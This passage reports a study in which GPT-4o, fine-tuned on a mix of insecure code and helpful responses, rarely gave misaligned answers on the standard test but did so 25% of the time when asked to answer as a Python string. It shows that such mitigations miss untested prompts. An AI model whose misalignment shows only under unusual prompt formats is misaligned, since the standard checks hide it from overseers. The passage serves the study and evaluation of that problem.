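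Neither measure covers untested prompts. Dubiński and colleagues found the same problem when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful responses instead of using inoculation. GPT-4o fine-tuned on a mix with 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time under the standard test. When they asked it to answer the same questions as a Python string, the rate was 25%.
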